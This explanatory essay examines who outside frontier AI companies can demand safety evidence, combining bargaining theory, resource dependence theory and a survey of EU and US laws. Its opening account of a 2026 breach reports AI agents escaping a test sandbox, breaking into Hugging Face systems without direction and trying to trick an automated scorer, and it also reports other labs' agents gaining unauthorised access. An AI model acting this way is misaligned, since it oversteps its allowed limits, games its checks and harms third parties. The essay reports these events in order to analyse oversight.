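# Who outside frontier AI companies can demand evidence of safety

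## What outsiders ask of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments, customers, investors and a good part of the public want to know how safe these models are and how carefully the companies handle them. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, which hold the models, training records, test results and incident logs. Outsiders can pay to use a released model and probe it for faults, but they can't probe an unreleased model or see what happened during the training of either.

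An outside advocate is a person or body without authority inside a developer that presses it to act more safely, or to show that it does. The term covers both a state attorney general with a subpoena and a campaign group with a petition. Brundage's essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US presidential election, set a high bar for what such advocates would need to know. They should have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or let its model be stolen. They should also be confident that it plans no deliberate harm, and that its statements about risks and uses are accurate and complete. Completeness is harder to check than accuracy because an omission leaves an outsider little to find. Brundage conceded that the necessary information might compromise security,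 privacy or intellectual property, so a developer can have good reasons to keep some of its records closed.

### The July 2026 breach and the incidents after it

Many of the demands that outsiders made in the autumn of 2026 go back to one event. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning programs in which a model takes long series of actions on its own, and it had lowered their usual tendency to refuse such work. The agents got out of a test environment that was closed off from the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July, with no person directing them, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

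Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly took responsibility the next day.

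It is still unclear who discovered what. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they no longer worked. The California Attorney General goes further in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, writing that by OpenAI's own account it became aware only after Hugging Face informed it. All three accounts could be partly true if an internal alert was followed a day later by a conversation with Hugging Face, but nobody without access to the logs can settle the question.

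OpenAI also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which is based on the company's own technical report. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), drawing on a UN scientific panel, add in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Outsiders therefore depend on a developer both to examine its own records and to tell them what it found.

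After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of real organisations. Anthropic already had these transcripts, but the disclosure gave it a reason to search them. Meta reported a similar discovery, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also saw agents take unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). That tally comes from a small trade site and may be wrong.

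In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, as Global News reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. A day later, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By the time California sued OpenAI in November, the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control and had told state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The figures measure different things, and only the companies could say at present how many of the tens of thousands of incidents would qualify as losses of control.

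### Safety signals and their cost

A safety signal is an action or disclosure from which outsiders can infer how safe a developer's models and practices are. The easiest kind to give is a promise, which requires almost nothing of the developer at first. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI pledged the same. But a developer can revise its promises. Anthropic had already amended a core principle of its safety policy that year, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

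Disclosures give outsiders more evidence to examine. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer issues with a model. The card's length does not guarantee that its evidence is reliable or complete, because Anthropic ran the tests and chose what to report.

In a checked disclosure, someone other than the developer has examined the underlying material. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to analyse the Hugging Face breach, and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. From these records, they corrected OpenAI's account in a 91-page report. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to obtain the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated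 scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting them. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI chose the period the groups examined, 7 to 13 July, and the trouble had begun in May. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt it had given the agents.

Outsiders can also look for actions that cost a developer money or time. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale because it judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced, and instead gave access to selected technology partners. Outsiders could see that the model was not on sale, but not what the decision cost Anthropic, because refusing to sell a model also advertises how strong it is. After the breach, OpenAI reported that strict infrastructure controls had slowed its research,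 but outsiders have only the company's word for the slowdown.

The best-known treatment of such sacrifices is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, published by CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, which is part of why the report drew so much attention. Dewey Murdick, who then headed CSET, explained its starting point to Axios (2023): a company that says "trust me" and pays nothing for saying it has given nobody a reason to trust it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner therefore look at statements and actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They distinguish four ways to create that price:

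- Tying hands: the sender commits itself in public, for example to test its models, and loses face if it does not.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the outset, for example by building test facilities.
- Instalment costs: the sender goes on paying later, for example through continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can earn the money back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

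*Decoding Intentions* gives a corporate example: Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar capability. The paper contrasts this with the frantic corner-cutting that the launch of ChatGPT seemed to set off, and classes the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company lost its lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The loss is plausible, given what ChatGPT went on to earn. The motive is harder to verify, because outsiders know it mostly from Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the delay calmed the race. If rivals already had a fair idea of what Claude could do, holding it back did little to reduce the pressure on them.

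A signal is costly, in the strict sense, if an unsafe or insincere developer would lose more by sending it, or by going back on it, than a safe and sincere one would. If delaying a release would hurt a careless company no more than a careful one, the delay would not help anyone tell them apart, however expensive it was. How often real signals meet this condition is an empirical question. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn that companies may assess costs differently from the governments watching them, and that openness meant as a signal can conflict with privacy and security.

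### Asking for evidence and asking for change

Outside advocates may ask a developer for evidence, such as by publishing its test results, admitting an evaluator or handing over its incident log. They may instead ask it to change its conduct, such as by isolating its test environments properly, postponing a release or stopping a training run. A company can meet every demand for evidence and carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

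Evidence that a developer discloses can support later legal action, as it did in California's case against OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI told his office of the 80-odd losses of control. Bonta sued on 16 November, seeking an injunction, an order to abate the alleged public nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI's admission let him present the July breach as part of a larger pattern than the public record showed.

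OpenAI's earlier assurances also helped him. The state argues in part that the company misled the public by claiming strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. To support that argument, the state needs both the company's claim and later evidence against it. A public assurance can therefore create legal risk for the company that makes it. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The subpoena did not give the state full access to OpenAI's records. The state complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively, that it published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The last objection has some merit, because California built its complaint partly on what OpenAI had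 disclosed voluntarily. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes the results gives a plaintiff more to use than one that never looks. If other companies search or disclose less as a result, the next demand for evidence will be harder to win.

Toner argued in a 2026 op-ed, summarised by CSET, that the Hugging Face attack had exposed a blind spot in AI policy, and that oversight must cover the systems companies use internally as well as those they test before release. An advocate who asks only about products will miss the systems used internally.

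### Who does the asking

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys who can influence how a company governs its AI. It lists managers, workers and investors inside the company, and business partners, competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments outside it. Two of its cases show these groups working together. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, after press coverage and protests by its workers. In 2020 Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped supplying facial recognition to police under pressure from nonprofits, the public, governments and some of their own management.

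In both cases the advocates wanted a change of conduct, and they could check whether they had got it by seeing whether a company supplied the police. Outsiders cannot check whether a developer has properly contained an unreleased model, which largely explains why advocates who care about frontier AI spend so much of their effort on getting any evidence.

The table lists the main outsiders. It includes funders because an investor without a vote or a board seat has no more authority over a safety test than a customer has, although Cihon, Schuett and Baum count funders as insiders.

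| Actor | What it can withhold or impose | What it depends on developers for |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Laws, subpoenas, lawsuits, penalties, public contracts | Incident reports, technical knowledge, tax revenue, AI for their own use |
| Campaign groups | Public criticism, protest, lawsuits, praise | Published promises and disclosures to hold companies to |
| Funders | Capital, and the conditions attached to it | Financial returns, honest accounts of risk |
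| Suppliers | Chips, computing power, data | Very large orders |
| Customers | Revenue, contract terms | The models, and the system cards by which to judge them |
| Insurers | Cover, and its price | Records of incidents and losses |
| Researchers and evaluators | Criticism, and a credible endorsement | Access to models, transcripts and staff |

Outsiders' dependence on AI developers can weaken their power to demand evidence. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI even though the AI industry has helped to repair the state's budget. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that budget projections credit that money with helping to turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Evaluators depend on developers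 more directly, since METR and Redwood could not have written their report without OpenAI's transcripts. Insurers have a different problem. They can price a data breach once they have the loss records, but no premium covers a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum say they did not analyse whether the actions they list are feasible. Outsiders who can withhold something from a developer have leverage only when refusing their request would be worse for the developer than agreeing to it.

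## When a developer gives in to a demand

A developer that receives a demand for evidence can agree or refuse, and either answer may cost it money. Suppose an outside advocate asks for a detailed report on safety incidents. The developer has to pay staff to prepare it, and the contents may embarrass the company or help someone sue it. Let C be the total cost of agreeing. If the developer refuses, the advocate may do what it threatened, such as bring a lawsuit or cancel a contract. Let L be the loss that would follow, and p the chance that the advocate acts and the action bites. The report may also do the developer some good, perhaps by winning over a cautious customer, and B stands for that benefit. A developer that cares only about money will agree when

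C ≤ pL + B

A change in p alone can reverse the developer's decision. In an invented example, the report costs $20m, the threatened loss is $500m, and the report brings the developer no benefit of its own (B = 0). If p is 0.02, refusing costs $10m on average, so the developer refuses. Then a new law lets a regulator punish companies that withhold such reports, and p rises to 0.1. Refusing now costs $50m on average, so the developer hands the report over. The two options cost the same at p = 0.04. Without the law, an advocate could still have succeeded by finding customers whose extra business made the report worth more than $10m to the developer.

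*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) uses nearly the same condition for activist campaigns against companies. In its model, the company gives in if its profit after conceding, plus any reward from the activist, is at least its current profit minus the harm the activist would do. If the activist may fail to raise enough money, the model discounts both the reward and the harm. An advocate that can't fund a campaign may also be unable to deliver the praise it promised, since a seal of approval can require continual auditing. A developer should therefore count B in full only if the benefit doesn't depend on the advocate.

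### Which threats a developer will believe

A threat is credible if, once the developer has refused, the advocate would rather carry it out than let the matter drop. If a business customer threatens to cancel a contract worth $5m to the developer, but switching to another model would cost the customer $30m, the developer can expect the customer to stay. Threats that would hurt the advocate more than the developer often fail for this reason, but some advocates would accept heavy losses because they care a great deal about the outcome or their own reputation.

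The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group that supplies most of Baron and Diermeier's examples, expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1m a year, out of a total annual budget of $2m to $2.5m. Dropping a campaign once a company had refused would have saved a lot of money, but the group expected to confront other companies later, and they would remember that it had backed down. It campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it was clear early on that they were unlikely to change much. Carrying out a threat can also attract press coverage and donations, which recover some of the cost.

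The developer must also believe that agreeing will prevent the threatened harm. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with this point about threats between states. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who thinks stopping will prevent the shot. The condition above assumes that agreeing removes the threat altogether. If agreeing leaves a probability q of the same harm, the developer should compare C with (p − q)L + B. In the invented example, with p at 0.1, a q of 0.08 would cut the value of conceding from $50m to $10m, and the developer would again refuse.

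A developer that gives in to a demand for evidence may be punished anyway. This risk is greater than with most other demands because the evidence itself may be used against the developer, as when OpenAI's disclosures helped California sue it. An attorney general can hardly promise to ignore whatever a report contains. A more limited promise may be possible, such as lower penalties for incidents that a developer reports itself, but other plaintiffs could still sue.

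### How the two sides split the gain

With p at 0.1, the developer would have paid up to $50m to avoid the threat, so a $20m report leaves it $30m better off than refusing would. The advocate might therefore ask for more. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, set just low enough that the company prefers to agree. Here that would mean a report costing the full $50m. Most advocates can't dictate terms like this, so the two sides haggle over how many months of logs to include or how much to black out.

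The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution for haggling of this kind in 1950. It starts from each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if they reach no agreement. Let d_A be the advocate's outside option, d_D the developer's, and S the total value that the two could share by agreeing. An agreement then creates a gain of S − d_A − d_D. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. When the total is fixed and the two sides differ only in their outside options, the product is largest if they divide the gain equally. The advocate therefore receives

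u_A = d_A + (S − d_A − d_D)/2

In this example, S = 10 and d_A = 1, in invented units. If the developer's outside option is 6, the gain to divide is 3 and the advocate ends up with 2.5. If the developer's outside option falls to 2, the gain is 7, the advocate ends up with 4.5, and the developer's share drops from 7.5 to 5.5. If it were above 9, the two would have nothing to gain from an agreement and the developer would walk away.

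The same formula can be written as (S + d_A − d_D)/2, which shows that an advocate gains from a threat only when carrying it out would hurt the developer more than the advocate. Suppose the advocate can push the developer's outside option down from 6 to 2 only by an action that would also reduce the advocate's own from 1 to −3. The advocate's share stays at 2.5. If its outside option would fall to −5 instead, its share drops to 1.5, and it would have done better not to make the threat, even if the developer fully believes it.

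The arithmetic assumes that both sides' benefits are measured in the same unit and can be transferred between them, which isn't quite true of safety evidence. A developer can't hand over half of an incident log and expect the advocate to learn half as much, because the important entry may be in the other half. Nash's solution shows the direction in which outside options move a settlement, but it can't be used to value a particular disclosure.

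### Where leverage comes from

Both formulas take the threat and the outside options as given. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) offers an account of where they come from, known as resource dependence theory. An organisation needs things from outside, and those who supply them can make demands. The theory borrows its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. As Davis and Cobb (2009) summarise it in *Resource Dependence Theory*, one party has power over another when it controls something the other values and can't get elsewhere. Two parties can have this power over each other, as when General Motors needed Fisher Body for car bodies and Fisher Body needed General Motors to buy them.

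Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, give Pfeffer and Salancik's three tests of dependence: how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and how few alternatives exist. Importance and a lack of alternatives make L large, and discretion affects p. Every company needs electricity, but an electricity company can't simply refuse to sell it, so it has little leverage despite the damage a power cut would do.

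Companies also work to reduce their dependence, and Davis and Cobb rank the methods by how much freedom a company gives up with each. A company can line up alternative suppliers, or grow so large that a government will protect it. It can join an association or form an alliance. It can give the source of the pressure a seat on its board, which trades some control for support, or buy the other company outright. A developer facing a demand has most of these choices too, so an advocate who assumes that the developer's outside option won't change may overestimate the strength of its own position.

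The evidence for resource dependence is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Davis and Cobb point out that Pfeffer and Salancik tested their claims about mergers and shared directors on whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for individual companies. The original data also appeared to show competitors sharing directors, which US law had banned since 1914, probably because the industry categories were so broad that they included companies that did not compete. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*, complained that scholars had more of a metaphor than a testable theory, and Wry (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, took up the same criticism. Casciaro and Piskorski proposed separating the imbalance of power between two parties from their dependence on each other. Nash's formula makes a similar distinction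 between the difference in outside options, which determines who gets more, and the gain from agreeing, which measures how much both would lose by failing to agree.

Managers may never weigh a threat from someone they have not noticed. In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of stakeholder salience, the priority that managers give to competing claims. In their theory, salience increases as managers see more of three attributes in a claimant: power, legitimacy and urgency. A claimant has power if it can impose its will, legitimacy if people regard its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is pressing and matters a great deal to the claimant.

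In the bargaining model, salience affects managers' estimate of p, which may differ from its true value. California's attorney general had the power to investigate companies before July 2026, and the Hugging Face breach gave him a pressing reason to use it against OpenAI. A campaign group with a legitimate and urgent complaint but no power may do best to take it to an official like him. But a developer can take a claimant seriously, estimate the threat correctly, and still conclude that it would lose less by refusing.

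The third theory concerns advocates who apply pressure without the state. Baron's *Private Politics* (2003) gave that name to conflicts the parties try to settle without relying on law or government. Its models include a contest between an activist and a company for public support, and bargaining to end a boycott. The theory mainly adds to the concession condition that L depends on a chain of other people's decisions, and that an activist can choose where in the chain to start.

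The Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. The public hardly knew Boise Cascade, so the group went to businesses that sold wood and paper products, including Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's. Lowe's agreed before the group had run a single advertisement. Boise Cascade, which now stood to lose part of its market, then agreed to stop the logging. Baron and Diermeier also cite Monroe Friedman's study of campaigns against animal testing. The campaigns succeeded against cosmetics companies but failed against pharmaceutical companies, whose customers can't easily switch. Baron and Diermeier chose these cases to illustrate a model, so the cases don't establish how often campaigns work, but they fit the idea that whether customers have alternatives matters.

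Activists may also choose a company because it is likely to give in, even if a rival behaves worse. The Rainforest Action Network picked Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed action on climate change more strongly. Ford had a more prominent single brand and a chairman who sympathised with environmental causes. If the same reasoning applies in AI, a developer that talks a lot about safety will receive more demands than one that says little.

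Private politics and the law can overlap, because a campaign may attract politicians and make new regulation more likely. This increases what a company expects to lose by refusing the campaign's demands.

### Coalitions, deadlines, rivals and repeated dealings

Advocates can strengthen their position by agreeing on what to ask for. Suppose three customers each demand a different $20m report, and each has a 0.1 chance of withdrawing $100m of business if refused. Refusing a customer costs the developer $10m on average, less than the $20m report, so it refuses all three. If the customers agree on one report, refusing costs $30m on average, so the developer supplies it. A coalition can also close off the developer's alternatives. Emerson's example, in Jaquette's notes, is of workers who join together so that their employer can't play one off against another. Emerson also thought the weaker party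 could improve its position by wanting less of what the stronger one offers, finding it elsewhere, or making the stronger one want more of what the weaker party has.

Coalitions are hard to keep together because anyone can read a published report, including those who did nothing to obtain it. Baron and Diermeier therefore treat support for campaigns as a free-rider problem. A loose coalition may also make the developer less willing to settle, since one member can't promise that the others will stop campaigning.

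A deadline forces the developer to answer. Without one, the developer can discuss a report for a year without ever refusing, so the advocate never has to carry out its threat. A deadline set by something outside the negotiation, such as the end of a contract, is more believable than one the advocate made up and could extend.

Timing also matters if one side is growing stronger. Yoder argues that a rising state may cooperate while others can still constrain it, so its good behaviour then is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. By analogy, a developer that badly needs capital might promise access and later withdraw it. An advocate who expects the developer to become less dependent should try to get the evidence now and be wary of a commitment to provide it later.

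A developer that agrees to a demand can fall behind its rivals if it alone has to slow down its research to document its incidents. This is partly what OpenAI objected to when it said California had singled it out. Baron and Diermeier note that the disadvantage is temporary if the activist goes on to target the competitors, and that the first company then has a reason to help the activist. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the group's next targets, and urge them to do the same. Rivals also strengthen customers' position, because customers can switch if another developer sells a comparable model with better evidence.

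When the same parties expect to meet again, the developer has to consider whether a concession will lead to more demands. In the first example, a developer facing a $50m expected loss would agree to one $20m report. But if agreeing meant it would have to meet two more demands of the same size, the total cost would be $60m, and it would do better to refuse the first. Baron and Diermeier find that companies with a reputation for giving in face harsher campaigns, because an activist can threaten severe harm without expecting to have to pay to carry it out. In their worked example, the threatened harm quadruples when the chance that a company is willing to concede rises from 50% to 80%.

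Baron and Diermeier also thought that activists had an advantage in building reputations, since they run many campaigns while most companies are seldom targets. This probably doesn't hold for frontier AI, where the few developers receive demands all the time and so have good reason to seem tough. Baron and Diermeier allowed the same exception for tobacco and alcohol.

A developer can try to avoid a campaign by improving its practices beforehand. In the same worked example, it may succeed with less than half the change that the campaign would have demanded. But the company gains nothing by moving early if the activist accepts the improvement and then makes its original demand as well. An advocate who wants developers to volunteer evidence therefore benefits from being known to leave cooperative companies alone.

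### Limits of the model

Nobody knows p with much precision. If managers know only that it is between 0.02 and 0.1, refusing costs between $10m and $50m in the first example and the report costs $20m, so they can't use the model to decide. The two sides may also disagree about p. A developer that puts it at 0.02 will refuse an advocate who knows it is 0.1, and they may end up in a lawsuit that both would rather have avoided. The advocate can't easily correct the developer's estimate by insisting that the threat is serious, because parties to this kind of bargaining have an incentive to exaggerate their resolve, as Yoder says of states.

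It is also hard to tell why a developer made a concession. It might publish a report because it feared a regulator, because a large customer wanted one, or because it had already planned to. Campaigners who had asked for the report could claim credit in each case.

The model simplifies by treating a developer as a single decision-maker. According to Jaquette's notes, Pfeffer and Salancik rejected the idea that organisations have goals of their own. In their view, decisions come from a dominant coalition of internal groups, some with more say than others. A company's lawyers, for example, may oppose a report that its sales staff want. An advocate could then win by giving one group more influence, even if the company's overall costs and benefits have not changed.

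Money isn't the only motive. Baron and Diermeier assume that some companies will refuse on principle, whatever the threat. Davis and Cobb describe managers who care about their organisation's survival and their own autonomy, sometimes more than about profit. The head of a developer may turn away an evaluator whose approval would bring in customers, just to keep outsiders out. Another may publish damaging results at a loss because it seems right. The formula can include both motives if loss of autonomy is added to C and moral satisfaction to B. But if those values can be chosen after the decision, every decision will satisfy the condition, so an advocate has to estimate them beforehand.

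## The case that governments hold the decisive leverage

A legislature can require incident reports, set a fine for withholding them, and apply both to every developer that sells in its territory. A customer that wants such a report has to make refusal expensive, convince the developer that its threat is real, and hope that the developer's rivals face the same demand.

People who think governments hold the decisive leverage point to three powers that governments combine. Only a government can compel a company to hand over records it wants to keep private. Private plaintiffs sometimes get records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, but they need a court to enforce it. A government can also punish false statements, which makes a developer's reports more believable. Finally, it can bind all competitors at once, which lowers each one's cost of agreeing. Suppose a report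 costs a developer $5m in staff time and another $15m in business lost to rivals that publish nothing. If the rivals must publish too, the cost falls to about $5m.

Governments also avoid some of the problems that weaken other advocates. Taxes pay for prosecutors, so free riders can't leave a case short of money as they can a campaign. A state expects to deal with the same companies for decades, which gives it a reason to carry out a threat even when a single case isn't worth the expense. A legislature can also promise lower penalties for incidents that a developer reports itself, and it can hold other plaintiffs to the same terms.

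### What the laws require

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents and other information it needs to check compliance. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model.

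The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Developers may doubt that it would ban a model, because a ban would also deprive European customers of it. A fine is a more credible threat, since the Commission fined Google €890m under another digital law in July 2026. The Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $600m for a developer with a turnover of $20bn.

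In the United States, states have passed laws before Congress has. The table compares the AI Act with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026.

| Measure | Who must disclose | What they must provide | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most capable models, also evaluations, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
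| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500m | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 1 January 2026 | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
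| Federal draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | A safety framework, risk findings before each release, incident reports, and an independent audit every six months | Not law | $1m per violation per day |

SB 53 applies to more than released products, since large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. But developers write those frameworks themselves, may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and don't have to undergo an independent audit.

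SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it under this law.

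Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. In the concession condition, this defence raises B, the benefit of agreeing, whereas most laws raise L, the loss from refusing. However, developers could shop for a lenient certifier unless the state was willing to remove bad ones. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem. Under its 2025 text, AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency from 2027 before carrying out audits required by state law, and members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct.

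### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft. It went further than SB 53 mainly through its audits. Auditors would have full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1bn in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action.

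The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the separate bills for a floor vote in December. That would be fast for a bill that had not yet had a hearing. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

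The main dispute is over what the states would give up. The June draft would bar them for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). A single federal rule would bind every developer in the country. But the audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a developer might only have to wait for them to lapse.

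Congress has rejected broader limits on the states before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June that effort had stalled in the courts.

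*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that senators were discussing a stronger bill. Negotiators wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. With the power to block a release, the government could make developers satisfy officials before selling a model.

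### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

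Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv about the first requests but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned over the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews reporting. The subjects Virkkunen listed closely match those of the August requests, so she may have been describing the same letters.

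When the AI Office found the documents insufficient, it could use its legal powers to ask again, whereas a campaign group could only have complained. It is unclear how much legal force the AI Office's request had. The Commission can send a simple request or issue one by formal decision, which carries more force. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the form of the letters to the two companies was not public, but Mätzler says the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". As of October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction.

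The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an industry-wide investigation. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, says it followed the Hugging Face breach and warns that such investigations can take years. Axios had reported in September that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. If so, the breach can't have been the only cause. The FTC normally investigates in private, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or announces a settlement.

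State attorneys general have been quicker. According to the Florida Attorney General, Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by November at least eight states were suing the company over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users. Fifteen states also demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. Such a demand takes very little effort and reduces the risk that logs disappear before anyone decides whether to sue.

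### California's suit against OpenAI

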